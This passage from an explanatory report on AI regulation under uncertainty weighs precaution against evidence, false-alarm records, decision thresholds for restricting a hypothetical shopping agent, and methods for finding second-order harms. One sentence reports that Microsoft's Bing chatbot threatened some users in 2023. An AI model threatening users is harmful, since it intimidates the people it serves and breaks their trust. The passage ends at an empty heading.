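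Casper and colleagues go further and argue that a lack of evidence can be a reason to regulate. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. Casper and colleagues accept that poor understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence. Their 15 proposals include registering the most advanced models with the government, independent risk assessments, monitoring reports after release and protection for whistleblowers.

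They also argue that the evidence is skewed. Companies choose what to disclose, and Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023. Researchers tend to study what they can measure, and most effects on society are hard to measure in a laboratory. A good record can also mislead. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before the 1986 disaster, and that success made it easier to neglect safety warnings.

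Casper and colleagues compare recent calls for more evidence with the tobacco industry's. They quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who came to believe that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". The comparison is a useful warning about motives, but it isn't evidence that any particular AI harm is real. Many people with no stake in AI companies also want more evidence.

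The distinction between process and substantive rules is the most convincing part of their argument. A government can register a model without taking any view of what the model will do, so the charge of speculation mostly doesn't apply to registration. But the distinction doesn't help much with the harder decision of whether to hold back a system while the evidence is still thin.

### Regulating a general-purpose model before anyone knows its uses

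In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, a report for the American Enterprise Institute think tank, Howell (2024) argues that ordinary risk management depends on knowledge nobody has. Generative AI will enter human systems that are themselves poorly understood, and rules based on known risks can't prevent harms nobody could have foreseen. Howell considers some harm inevitable while society learns, and favours rules for specific uses, together with redress and insurance.

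Insurance would work well for the shopping agent's mistaken orders, since the company knows who lost money and how much. It would work badly for most second-order harms. If sellers adapt to the agent by raising prices for everyone else, the shoppers who pay more may never find out why, and a court would struggle to decide which company owes them money. A run on several banks might also cost more than any insurer could pay. Bengio and colleagues make the related point that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace.

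Howell's preference for rules about specific uses is more persuasive, and some supporters of precaution share it. Botes (2023), in *Regulating scientific and technological uncertainty*, supports applying the precautionary principle where AI meets human genomics, but criticises the European Union's 2021 draft AI law for defining AI so broadly that it might have covered a pocket calculator. A precaution aimed at the shopping agent's ability to move savings is much easier to justify than one aimed at AI agents in general.

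### Incumbents and rivals

Restrictions can protect the firms that already dominate a market. Castro and McLaughlin point out that in 2017 a group representing the taxi industry urged New York to ban self-driving cars for 50 years because it feared massive job losses. Rules that apply equally to every firm can have a similar effect, since a large company can spread the cost of compliance over more customers.

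One answer is to exempt smaller developers by applying the rules only above a threshold of spending or computing power. Casper and colleagues admit that these thresholds are poor measures of danger, but they think this hardly matters for process rules, because the worst result is that some companies do unnecessary paperwork. They also note that incumbents can benefit from inaction. By their count, a prominent 2024 article calling for "science- and evidence-based AI policy" didn't disclose the business affiliations of five of its 17 authors.

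The problem of rivals is harder to answer. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that drastic interventions could make things much worse, and that governments should focus on reducing uncertainty and on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. They developed the argument a year later in the institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. Nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium, a requirement that is hard to get around. AI has no comparable bottleneck, and they estimate that openly available models are only months behind the best closed ones. A government determined to keep dangerous capabilities out of circulation would therefore need ever stricter controls, such as licences for each release and limits on what researchers can publish.

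Their historical example is encryption. The US government restricted the export of encryption software and wanted guaranteed access to private communications because it feared criminals would hide from the police. Courts and later administrations rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

Narayanan and Kapoor would allow some precaution, but they think it needs a stronger justification than a response to demonstrated harm does, especially if it burdens people who aren't responsible for the harm or bypasses normal lawmaking. They also accept that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. They are replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's dangers are unpredictable enough to justify keeping some products off the market.

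A delay of a few months helps more against some threats than others. It could give banks time to set limits on automated withdrawals before the shopping agent is released, but it would achieve little if the banks did nothing with the time or if a rival released a similar agent the following week.

Competition is also an argument for common rules. As Bengio and colleagues explain, a company that delays a model for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious competitor. A rule that binds every company in a market removes this disadvantage, but it doesn't bind companies elsewhere, and governments may similarly worry about falling behind other countries.

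### Does international law already require precaution?

If every state had to regulate AI, cautious countries would have less to fear from the others. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that states already have this duty. It claims that the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law, and says that the right to life requires states to actively protect people as well as refrain from killing them. It concludes that the two together oblige states to reduce the threat of human extinction from AI, even though scientists do not agree on how likely it is.

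The first step of the argument is the easiest to dispute. Botes reports that there is still no global consensus on the principle's status in international law, although it appears in most environmental treaties since the 1990s and France added it to its constitution in 2005. A state that denies it is bound by the principle would not accept the argument's conclusion.

Even if the argument succeeds, Druzin and colleagues are concerned with extinction, so the duty wouldn't cover a bank run or a change in how employers hire. Governments would also be left to argue over what kind of regulation satisfies a general duty to regulate. For now, officials who want to restrict an AI product need a basis in their own country's law.

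### Early warnings that governments ignored

The European Environment Agency's case studies are the best-known evidence that waiting can cause harm. Doctors and scientists reported injuries from radiation in 1896, a credible warning about asbestos came in 1898, and researchers warned about chlorofluorocarbons in 1974. The studies cover these and eleven other hazards for which there were early warnings but nobody took preventive action in time.

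The cases show that long and harmful delays have repeatedly occurred when conclusive proof was lacking. They can't show how often early warnings turn out to be right, because they were chosen from hazards now known to be harmful, which leaves out false alarms.

The editors were aware of the gap. According to *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, they invited industry representatives to submit examples of precautions that had proved unnecessary, but no suitable ones emerged. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner therefore looked for false alarms themselves in that paper, a chapter in the agency's second volume.

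### The review of 88 alleged false alarms

Hansen and Tickner searched the literature, interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks, and compiled 88 cases that someone had called a false alarm. Most came from a handful of works, several of them by critics of environmental regulation. Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a genuine false alarm only if the authorities had taken regulatory measures against a suspected risk and later science had shown with "high confidence", which they set at 67% or more, that the activity didn't pose that risk.

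They classified the cases themselves, consulting reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization first, then national reviews if there were no recent international ones, and finally articles in scientific journals. The risk was real in about a third of the cases, and the science was still unsettled in another third. Most of the rest were alarms that never led to regulation, cases where critics had looked at only one of several dangers, or precautions that created a new risk while reducing the old one. Only four were genuine false alarms, all of them American.

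| Case | What the authorities did | Why it proved unnecessary |
|---|---|---|
| Southern corn leaf blight, 1971 | Planned for farmers to plant extra corn | The disease returned but did much less damage |
| Swine flu, 1976 | Set out to vaccinate the whole population | The epidemic never came |
| Saccharin, 1977 | Required a cancer warning on labels | The way it causes cancer in rats appears irrelevant to humans |
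| Food irradiation, from the late 1960s | Withdrew one approval and delayed others | Later reviews found the food safe for consumers |

Four out of 88 is less than 5%, but this isn't the error rate of precaution, because the 88 cases include only measures that somebody had criticised. They certainly leave out justified precautions that nobody has called a false alarm, and they may also leave out needless ones that nobody wrote about.

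The definition also makes genuine false alarms rare. It excludes any case where the science is unsettled, although some of these may eventually prove harmless. Safety is much harder to establish than danger. The International Agency for Research on Cancer, for example, had put only one substance in its "probably not carcinogenic" category. Hansen and Tickner count only cases that led to regulatory action, which excludes the scare over a supposed link between autism and the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. Health agencies kept recommending the vaccine, but vaccination rates in Britain still fell.

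Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that their judgements were partly subjective and that other researchers might sort the cases differently. They were also writing for an agency whose first volume had argued for acting on early warnings. Given both points, their conclusion that fear of false alarms is "misplaced" is stronger than this evidence can support. It does seem safe to conclude that someone who calls a precaution hysterical should have to show that the danger was absent, because even on a list drawn largely from critics of regulation, real risks outnumbered confirmed false alarms by about seven to one.

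In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of flu, and one died. The strain resembled the one that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919. President Ford's government put $135 million into producing vaccines and vaccinated 40 million people. The epidemic never arrived, but the vaccination programme led to some deaths.

Hansen and Tickner don't think the decision was obviously wrong given what officials knew. One member of the advisory committee had suggested a middle course of making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic, but the committee never properly discussed this. Some accounts say that the director of the Center for Disease Control and a few others dismissed the idea during a break because they thought distributing the vaccine would take too long. They may have been right, but an open discussion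 would have tested that assumption.

Hansen and Tickner also dispute the claim that precaution stifles innovation. They argue that strict regulation can open a market to newcomers. Saccharin, for example, had discouraged companies from developing more expensive sweeteners. This is a fair reply to the argument about incumbents, but it doesn't help a company whose harmless product carries a cancer warning.

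### Deaths after Japan's nuclear shutdown

Hansen and Tickner's count of false alarms leaves out much of what critics worry about, because they put precautions that create new risks in a separate category. The economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi examined one such risk in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019). After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Japan shut down its nuclear reactors and replaced their output with power from fossil fuels, which raised electricity prices. People used less electricity, and the economists found that more people died in very cold weather. They estimated that these additional deaths outnumbered the deaths from the accident itself.

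The deaths were an indirect harm of the precaution. Switching off the reactors raised prices, and people died because of how households responded to the increase. An official who compared only the dangers of running the reactors with the cost of replacement fuel would have missed these deaths.

The comparison with the accident doesn't settle whether the shutdown was a mistake. Closing the other reactors couldn't save anyone from an accident that had already happened, but it lowered the chance of another one, and the deaths from cold should be weighed against that benefit. The economists' comparison also leaves out any harm from the extra air pollution, which would count against the shutdown. This is a single case, and a sudden national shutdown makes the harms of precaution unusually large and easy to detect, so we can't infer from it how much harm a typical precaution does. It also doesn't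 show that every shutdown would have had this effect, since the government might have prevented some of the deaths by helping people with their heating bills.

### How far the record applies to AI

Most of these cases involve a substance or technology that stayed much the same while scientists studied it. Asbestos, for example, was as dangerous in 1950 as it was in 1898. AI developers replace their models within months, so researchers may finish studying one after most people have stopped using it. Many AI alarms may therefore never be resolved as clearly as the one over saccharin, and a future review of 88 AI cases would probably find even more of them unsettled.

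The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) draws a broader contrast in its *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026), where it argues that AI is a general-purpose technology, that many of the most important actors are private companies, and that the risks emerge from interactions among capabilities, institutions and infrastructure. These differences weaken the analogy with chemicals most for second-order harms. A toxicologist can feed saccharin to rats, but no equivalent test can show whether employers will stop reading job applications. If they do stop, there will be several possible explanations.

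The comparison with past cases holds better for incentives. AI companies, like asbestos and tobacco companies, know things about their products that outsiders don't, and they benefit from delay when the evidence is unfavourable. Mistaken precautions may be easier to correct in AI, though. A regulator could lift a limit on the shopping agent's transfers in an afternoon, whereas American regulators withdrew approval for irradiated bacon in 1968 and didn't allow irradiated spices until 1983. How quickly a regulator would lift the limit depends on whether anyone is required to review it.

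Japan's experience is also relevant to that limit. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the limit stops the agent from moving more than $500 a day, and that this causes one user in 1,000 to miss an urgent payment each year. Across 10 million users, that is 10,000 missed payments a year. Some of these users might lose a home or a car, or turn to an expensive lender. The regulator could avoid most of this by exempting rent and loan payments, but only if someone had considered how users would respond to the limit as well as to the agent.

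## Working out how much evidence is enough

A regulator who wants to limit the shopping agent's transfers may have a worrying simulation but won't have proof. How much evidence the regulator needs depends on how bad it would be to restrict harmless transfers and how bad it would be to allow harmful ones. Scientists usually don't weigh these harms when they test a hypothesis. In many fields they accept a 5% risk of a false positive by convention, whatever they are studying. Kaivanto argues that the precautionary principle compensates for the gap between this convention and what policymakers need, and proposes a threshold that depends on how much harm each kind of error would do. The method comes from signal detection theory, a branch of statistics about deciding whether a noisy reading contains a real signal.

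### The threshold

Suppose the regulator runs thousands of simulated copies of the agent through a week of bad news about a bank, and scores how closely their withdrawals coincide. Harmless agents score 0 on average and harmful ones score higher, but the two groups overlap. In Kaivanto's simplest version, the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the regulator restricts any agent that scores above a threshold, x*. The threshold depends on four quantities:

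- **p** is the probability, before the test, that the agent is harmful.
- **d** is the gap between the average scores of harmful and harmless agents. At d = 0 the test is no better than tossing a coin. At d = 1 a harmful agent outscores a harmless one about 76% of the time, and at d = 2 about 92% of the time.
- **F** is the cost of a false alarm, which means restricting an agent that would have been harmless.
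- **M** is the cost of a missed harm, which means allowing an agent that turns out to be harmful.

The regulator should restrict the agent when the expected cost of a missed harm is greater than the expected cost of a false alarm. A harmful agent is exp(dx − d²/2) times as likely as a harmless one to get a score of x, so the condition is:

p × M × exp(dx − d²/2) > (1 − p) × F

Taking natural logarithms and solving for x gives the threshold:

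x* = [ln(F/M) + ln((1 − p)/p) + d²/2] / d

The threshold falls as missed harms become more costly, so weaker evidence is enough. It rises as harm becomes less likely.

### Measuring the two costs

F and M each measure how much worse a wrong decision is than the right one in the same state of the world. If the agent is harmless, the right decision is to leave it unrestricted, so F is the $100 million a year that a needless limit on transfers costs users in the invented figures used earlier.

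If the agent is harmful, it would cause a net loss of $5 billion without the limit. With the limit, the loss would still be $3 billion, because savers would withdraw their money more slowly but would still panic. M is therefore $2 billion, and the ratio of F to M is 1 to 20. Using the full $5 billion would give a ratio of 1 to 50, but it would wrongly credit the limit with preventing the remaining $3 billion loss.

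These figures should also include any new danger the restriction creates. Kaivanto's example is the phase-out of chlorofluorocarbons. Some replacements proved toxic to laboratory animals, and some were many times more expensive, which slowed the spread of refrigeration in poorer countries. Such side effects raise F and lower M, so the regulator needs stronger evidence to act.

The ratio also differs between measures. Daily transfer reports cost $1 million a year, so their ratio would be 1 to 1,000 if early warning let the authorities prevent $1 billion of the damage.

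### Results for the shopping agent

The table assumes a 10% probability that the agent is harmful.

| F to M | d | Threshold x* | Harmless agents restricted | Harmful agents caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 1 | 2.70 | 0.35% | 4.5% |
| 1 to 20 | 1 | −0.30 | 62% | 90% |
| 1 to 1,000 | 1 | −4.2 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 to 20 | 2 | 0.60 | 27% | 92% |

When the two errors are equally bad, the regulator should almost never act on this test, because harm is unlikely to begin with and is still unlikely after a modest score.

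At a cost ratio of 1 to 20, even a score slightly below the average for harmless agents justifies the limit. About six in seven of the agents restricted under this rule would be harmless, but the expected cost of errors would be about $75 million per agent, compared with $90 million if the regulator restricted every agent and $200 million if it restricted none. A regulator who kept to the scientists' 5% convention would catch only 26% of the harmful agents, at an expected cost of about $153 million.

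At Love Canal, a suburban neighbourhood near Niagara Falls, investigators at first wrongly concluded that the area was safe, and it closed only later. *Perspective from the Literature on the Role of Expert Judgment* (2018) uses the case to argue for making it the priority to avoid missing harms, because residents risked their health, whereas a false alarm would only have cost money.

Improving the test from d = 1 to d = 2 cuts the expected cost of errors from $75 million to $41 million, so the regulator should be willing to pay up to $34 million per agent judged for the better test.

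### When to restrict, permit, or wait and monitor

At 1 to 1,000, the regulator should require the transfer reports whatever the test result, so it has no reason to wait for one. This is precaution in the strict sense, which Kaivanto identifies with the weak form of the precautionary principle. At the other extreme, false alarms are so much worse than missed harms that the regulator should permit the agent whatever the result. Between these extremes, the decision depends on the result, and Kaivanto calls this the zone for waiting and monitoring.

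The boundaries depend on how close to certainty the regulator wants to be. Kaivanto uses a margin of 0.004 as an illustration. With this margin, the regulator restricts without a test if the best threshold would clear fewer than about 0.4% of harmless agents, and permits without one if it would catch fewer than about 0.4% of harmful agents. With the same margin and p = 0.1, the zones are as follows.

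| Quality of test | Permit at once if M is less than | Restrict at once if M is more than |
|---|---|---|
| d = 0 | 9 times F | 9 times F |
| d = 0.5 | 2.1 times F | 39 times F |
| d = 1 | 0.4 times F | 210 times F |
| d = 2 | 0.006 times F | 13,000 times F |

When a test is useless, there is no middle zone, because waiting for its result wouldn't help. Kaivanto thinks this helps explain why debates about AI become polarised. People who don't trust the science act as if the test were useless (d = 0), so even a small disagreement about costs can leave one side wanting a ban and the other wanting no restrictions.

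"Wait and monitor" leaves one thing undecided, though. While the regulator waits, the agent has to be either on the market or off it.

### What waiting is worth

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers a similar choice, whether to develop a wilderness. Nobody can restore the wilderness afterwards, but people may later learn more about what it was worth, and developing it now means losing the chance to use that knowledge. Even a decision-maker who is not averse to risk should therefore require more than a positive expected value from an irreversible project.

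Economists call the value of keeping the choice open quasi-option value. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* defines it as the expected value of waiting minus the expected value of the better of the two commitments available now. Suppose lifting the limit on the agent's transfers can't be undone, because banks and savers would reorganise around fast transfers. The figures below are invented and show values in millions of dollars relative to keeping the limit permanently.

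| Choice | Agent harmless (90%) | Agent harmful (10%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift the limit now | 1,000 | −2,000 | 700 |
| Keep it for good | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait a year, learn the truth, then decide | 900 | 0 | 810 |
| Wait a year, learn nothing, then lift it | 900 | −2,000 | 610 |

A simple cost-benefit analysis would compare the first two rows and favor lifting the limit immediately. Waiting to learn the truth is better by $110 million, the quasi-option value, but a year in which nobody learns anything loses $90 million. Anyone who proposes a delay should therefore have to say what they expect to find out, how, and by when.

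Delay can also have irreversible effects. The OECD points out that postponing action on climate change avoids unrecoverable spending but allows irreversible warming. Quasi-option value is not always the most important consideration, either. In one study of Costa Rican forests that the OECD describes, uncertainty justified more conservation, but it mattered less than getting the ordinary valuations right.

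Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, show that when harm builds up with use, expecting to learn more later doesn't necessarily mean we should be more careful now. In their model, people consume a product in two periods and suffer damage in the second, in proportion to how much has accumulated. Between the periods, scientists learn something about how toxic the product is. The prospect of better science has two opposite effects on consumption in the first period. People expect to manage the danger more efficiently later, which encourages them to consume more today. But they may also get very bad news, and a cautious person prepares for that by consuming less.

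The second effect outweighs the first only if people are prudent enough. In economics, a prudent person saves more when their future income becomes riskier. Gollier and colleagues find that prudence must be more than twice as strong as risk aversion. In a common family of models, this requires relative risk aversion below 1. At exactly 1, losing a tenth of your income hurts equally whether you are rich or poor, and better science has no effect on today's choice. Estimates of relative risk aversion range from 0.1 to 100, so the condition may well fail.

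Irreversibility strengthens the case for restraint. In a numerical example with relative risk aversion of 0.5, better information cuts first-period consumption from 10 units to 4. If people can't remove any of the accumulated product later, consumption falls below 2. When relative risk aversion is 2, better information and irreversibility have opposite effects on consumption, so the result is ambiguous.

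People's dependence on the shopping agent probably builds up in a similar way, since a flaw does more damage when they have handed over more of their savings. In such a case, expecting better research is a weak reason for restraint unless the dependence is also hard to undo.

### How fast to adopt a transformative technology

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) apply similar reasoning to a whole economy. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one whose productivity grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, the damage is proportional to its productivity, and some sectors that have adopted it can't switch back. As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that there won't be one.

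A sector should switch to a new technology when its immediate gain in output exceeds the expected loss from being unable to switch back. That loss is the current probability that the technology is the disastrous kind, multiplied by the rate at which the disaster would arrive, the chance that the sector can't switch back, and the discounted value of what it would then lose. Adoption should therefore start in the sectors where the least damage is possible, and typically speed up as confidence grows that the technology is safe.

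In their numerical example, the initial probability of disaster is 20%, a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average, and half the sectors that adopt the technology can't switch back. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The old technology grows by 2% a year. If the new one grows by 2.6%, full adoption should take about 40 years, and if it grows by 3.8%, almost 60.

A better technology should spread more slowly when its potential damage is larger than its output. One reason is that the potential damage grows along with productivity. The other is that most of a fast-growing technology's benefits lie far in the future, so a short delay loses a smaller share of them. In sectors where the potential damage is smaller than the output, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

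The 40-year figure shouldn't be taken as a forecast, because it depends heavily on the assumption that a disaster would take an average of 20 years to show itself. Under that assumption, the absence of a disaster is weak evidence of safety for a long time. If the average were two years, the same equation would put full adoption at about 11 or 12 years. Acemoglu and Lensman stress how uncertain the parameters are, and they note that faster adoption could be best if regulation can prevent misuse. Their finding that companies adopt too quickly when they bear only part of the damage is more robust, because it holds whatever the right pace is.

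They also assume that people learn about the danger at the same rate however many sectors use the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and examines the opposite case, in which people can discover harm only through use. In his two-period model, if adoption is reversible, it is best to adopt either fully or not at all, and learning is a reason to adopt. Suppose the harm would be five times the benefit, and next year counts for 90% as much as this year. Without learning, adoption is worthwhile only if the probability of harm is below 20%, but learning raises that threshold to about 32% because people can stop after a bad first year. If adoption can't be reversed, partial adoption is best for a middle range of probabilities.

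Second-order harms make this disagreement hard to settle. They depend on wide use, which supports Gans's assumption about learning, but they are slow to reverse, which weakens his case for speed. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) recommend the obvious compromise, a partial release. In their model, a regulator either allows a system's release or requires a trial on a limited number of users, and then decides whether to approve or withdraw it. They assume that developers are more optimistic about harm than society is. A tax on harm can't fully correct for this because the regulator doesn't know how optimistic each developer is, but a required trial doesn't depend on knowing that. They cite Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to restrict access to its Claude Mythos model as an example of a limited release.

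In their model, the first users in a trial are the most informative. If a million users were certain to reveal the truth, then with one choice of parameters 10,000 users would have a 10% chance of revealing it and 250,000 users a 50% chance. This assumption is less convincing for second-order harms such as a bank run, because the first 10,000 users might reveal nothing about them. A clean result from a small trial should then hardly change p.

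### Problems with the inputs

The threshold is only as reliable as its inputs, and for a new AI system most of them are guesses. The record of past false alarms is too selective to use for estimating p. Estimating d requires examples of harmful agents, and there may not be any yet. Evaluators could build agents designed to move money together and check how well the test detects them, but real failures may look different. The bell curves are also assumed for convenience, and this assumption matters most at extreme thresholds, where the answer depends on how often very unusual scores occur.

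Even perfect data wouldn't settle the values of F and M. Kaivanto assumes a single set of costs for society as a whole and concedes that interest groups will fight over it. A saver who loses a deposit and a user who gets slightly worse interest rates are different people, so adding up their losses requires a judgement about fairness. For a general-purpose model, nobody can list the uses whose costs should count, so Kaivanto would apply the method only to specific applications. The method therefore suits the shopping agent's savings function but not the model underneath it.

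Some people will refuse to put a finite value on certain losses. If M is infinite, the threshold falls to minus infinity and the regulator must restrict the agent for any p above zero. If an opponent declares that lost innovation is infinitely bad too, the ratio is undefined and the calculation gives no threshold. This is another reason to reserve absolute rules for the worst outcomes. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, 2014) limits the principle to harm that could spread through a whole system and end in irreversible ruin, such as human extinction. A bank run would be terrible, but countries have recovered from bank runs, so the harm is finite and trade-offs still make sense.

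Interested parties can also manipulate d. Kaivanto notes that researchers who aren't independent can make results noisier, which makes harmful and harmless systems harder to tell apart. Whether this helps a company depends on the cost ratio. Suppose p is 0.1 and the ratio is 1 to 5. The regulator would catch nearly half of the harmful systems with d = 1 but permit practically everything with d = 0.2, so the company benefits from the worse test. If the ratio is 1 to 20, a test with d = 0.2 would lead the regulator to restrict practically everything, which benefits the company's opponents.

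A weak test is worse if the regulator doesn't know it is weak. If the regulator sets its threshold at −0.30 because it believes d is 1, but d is really 0.2, it will catch 69% of harmful agents instead of the 90% it expects, with no fewer false alarms. Somebody independent should measure how well the test works, whoever pays for it.

### Reporting a range of thresholds

Because the inputs involve so much guesswork, a single threshold would look far more precise than it is. An assessor can instead calculate the threshold for each plausible combination of inputs, as the table does for d = 1.

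| Probability of harm | F to M of 1 to 5 | 1 to 20 | 1 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.78 | 1.40 | −0.21 |
| 10% | 1.09 | −0.30 | −1.91 |
| 30% | −0.26 | −1.65 | −3.26 |

If the shopping agent scores 3, every combination of inputs supports the limit on transfers, so people don't need to agree on the inputs. If it scores −4, none does. If it scores 1.0, six of the nine combinations support the limit, but the assessor shouldn't simply go with the majority, because the combinations aren't equally likely.

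It is more useful to work backwards from the score to find where the decision changes. At a score of 1.0 and a 2% probability of harm, the limit is worthwhile if a missed harm would be more than about 30 times as bad as a false alarm. The required ratio falls to 5.5 at a 10% probability and 1.4 at 30%. If everyone agrees that a missed harm would be 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the limit is worthwhile when the probability of harm is above about 3%. Changing d, the quality of the test, to 0.5 or 2 raises that threshold only to 3.3% or 4.8%, so in this case the two sides can stop arguing about the test and present their evidence on the probability of harm.

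## Finding second-order harms before and after release

Nobody can estimate the probability of a harm they haven't thought of. Researchers and officials have several procedures for finding second-order harms. Any of these can contribute to a harm chain, a written sequence of causes leading from a system's use to a harm in society.

### The UK government's pre-mortem

*The Mitigating 'Hidden' AI Risks Toolkit* (2025) is a practical place to start. Government Communications, the UK government's communications service, wrote it while building Assist, a generative AI tool for its own staff that now supports work in more than 200 government organisations. The toolkit defines "hidden" risks as unintended consequences that go unnoticed until they become an obvious problem, and sorts them into six categories, each with prompting questions.

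| Category | Example of a question, paraphrased |
|---|---|
| Quality assurance | Will time pressure stop people from checking the output? |
| Task-tool mismatch | Could people use the tool for jobs it does badly? |
| Perceptions, emotions and signalling | Might staff see the tool as a threat to their jobs? |
| Workflow and organisational challenges | Could the tool take over the easy tasks and leave people with only tiring ones? |
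| Ethics | How quickly would anyone notice a harm? |
| Human connection and technological overreliance | Could people lose skills that matter to the public? |

A working group with varied skills first finds out what people use the tool for, then asks how each use could backfire. Government Communications calls this a "pre-mortem", in which the group imagines that the rollout has already failed and works out what went wrong. For Assist, the team interviewed and surveyed users, read random samples of anonymised prompts and held workshops. It listed over 100 hypothetical risks and cut them to 33 priorities.

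The toolkit's recruitment example describes a harm chain, though it doesn't use the term. An employer buys a tool that scores job applications and makes the training optional. A hiring manager assumes her employer wouldn't supply an untrustworthy tool, finds the scores plausible and doesn't ask a second person to check them. One shortlist made this way may do little damage, but if every manager does the same and the scores are biased, discrimination becomes part of how people get jobs. Telling managers to check the scores may not be enough. Government Communications cites research on judges who reviewed algorithmic bail recommendations, in which 90% of the overrides introduced more bias.

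The example is useful because each link is an ordinary decision that somebody could have made differently. But the toolkit is for organisations giving tools to their own staff, and few of its questions concern how competitors or suppliers would react. A team that used only this toolkit on the shopping agent could easily miss how sellers would react to it.

### Following consequences outward and back

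A futures wheel is better at identifying effects on people who don't use the system. Participants write the system's name in the middle of a sheet of paper, ask what would happen next if people used it, and write the answers around it. They then ask the same question about each answer. Three rounds are usually enough. For the shopping agent, the first round might produce "people stop visiting online shops", the second "shops stop paying for good websites", and the third "people without an agent find it harder to shop".

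Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*, had language models fill in the wheels for four products, including a chatbot companion and a toy that answers children's science questions. Six simulated participants, with attitudes ranging from alarmed to enthusiastic, worked through each product 30 times. An average run produced 86 to 110 consequences, depending on the product, which reduced to 27 to 47 distinct risks. Human experts working without AI listed 7 to 17 risks per product, and these were typically narrower.

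A panel of experts judged 93% of the models' risks to be systemic, meaning they could affect society widely. Seven senior specialists were stricter and accepted about 75%. These ratings are opinions about scope, and nobody yet knows which of the risks will materialise. The specialists rejected some risks as true of any AI product and others as too far-fetched, such as a collapse of social cohesion caused by chatbots that imitate the dead. They also added 19 risks the models had missed. One specialist asked what would happen if a child told the toy about being abused, and whether the school or the police would find out. The models seem good at producing a broad list of risks but much worse at identifying those that depend on how particular institutions work, so it makes sense for models to draft the list and people to correct it.

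Causal loop diagrams are designed to show effects that come back to strengthen or weaken their own cause, which a wheel shows poorly because it branches outward. The assessor lists the quantities that matter, draws an arrow from each cause to its effect and looks for closed loops. *Artificial intelligence and the transformation of higher education institutions* (2024) describes building such a diagram from published research and checking it with experts in the field.

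A reinforcing loop amplifies a change and a balancing loop dampens it. *Extending the Machine Learning Abstraction Boundary* (2020) gives the example of lending, where repaying a loan improves a borrower's credit score after a delay, and a better score makes it easier to borrow again. For some groups the same loop works in reverse, making it steadily harder to build credit. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes a similar loop in property, where AI recommendations influence what people buy and how much they pay, and their purchases become data for the next round of recommendations.

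The shopping agent could set off both kinds of loop. As more people use it, more sellers write their listings for it, which makes it work better and attracts more users. But if the choice of goods gets worse, some users will go back to shopping for themselves. The diagram doesn't show which loop is stronger. To find out, the assessor needs a simulation with actual quantities, for which modellers use stock-and-flow diagrams. *Participatory Problem Formulation for Fairer Machine Learning Through Community Based System Dynamics* (2020) explains that small clouds in these diagrams mark the edge of the model, and whatever flows into a cloud has no further effect. If the assessor puts sellers who go out of business into a cloud, the model won't show how their absence affects prices.

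### Mapping who controls what

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) comes from safety engineering in industries such as aviation and energy. Analysts who use it treat an accident as a failure of control, which can happen even when every component works. They follow four steps:

1. Name the losses to prevent.
2. Draw who controls whom, with instructions running down the page and feedback running up.
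3. Look for actions that would be unsafe if someone took them, failed to take them or took them at the wrong time.
4. Write short accounts of how those actions could come about and lead to a loss.

In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) applied the method to Avola, a rule-based tool that helps caseworkers in a Dutch city decide who qualifies for welfare. They worked with eight people from the municipality, the ombudsman's office and civil society groups, six of whom marked up a map of the system. The researchers then did the full analysis themselves.

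In one of their accounts, out-of-date records lead Avola to make a wrong recommendation. The caseworker accepts it because the tool supposedly just applies the law, and a claimant loses benefits. If the claimant complains, the complaint goes to the caseworker responsible for the case. Unless somebody tallies the complaints, nobody will see a pattern and ask the developer for a correction. The danger is realistic because the municipality's own rights assessment contained no error rate and described errors as too marginal to quantify.

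These accounts are hypothetical, and de Troya and colleagues found no evidence of rights violations in that assessment. No claimants took part. The ombudsman's staff added the least to the map, and one of them said the meeting between citizen and caseworker was "the only human connection" on the map.

In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) adapted STPA to AI after trying it on three systems. They added social losses to the list of losses, such as the loss of diversity when artists rely on image generators. They also found that a component's role can change. For example, a warning system advises doctors, but it is effectively in control once the hospital requires them to follow it. Finally, they added dangers that arise when an update changes what a system can do. The shopping agent, for instance, could start to favor different products overnight.

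STPA analysts define hazards within a boundary where people or automated agents have some control, so the method works less well on a market, which nobody controls. For the shopping agent, STPA suits the company's ranking rules and its complaints process for sellers better than the behaviour of thousands of independent shops.

### Asking experts and the people affected

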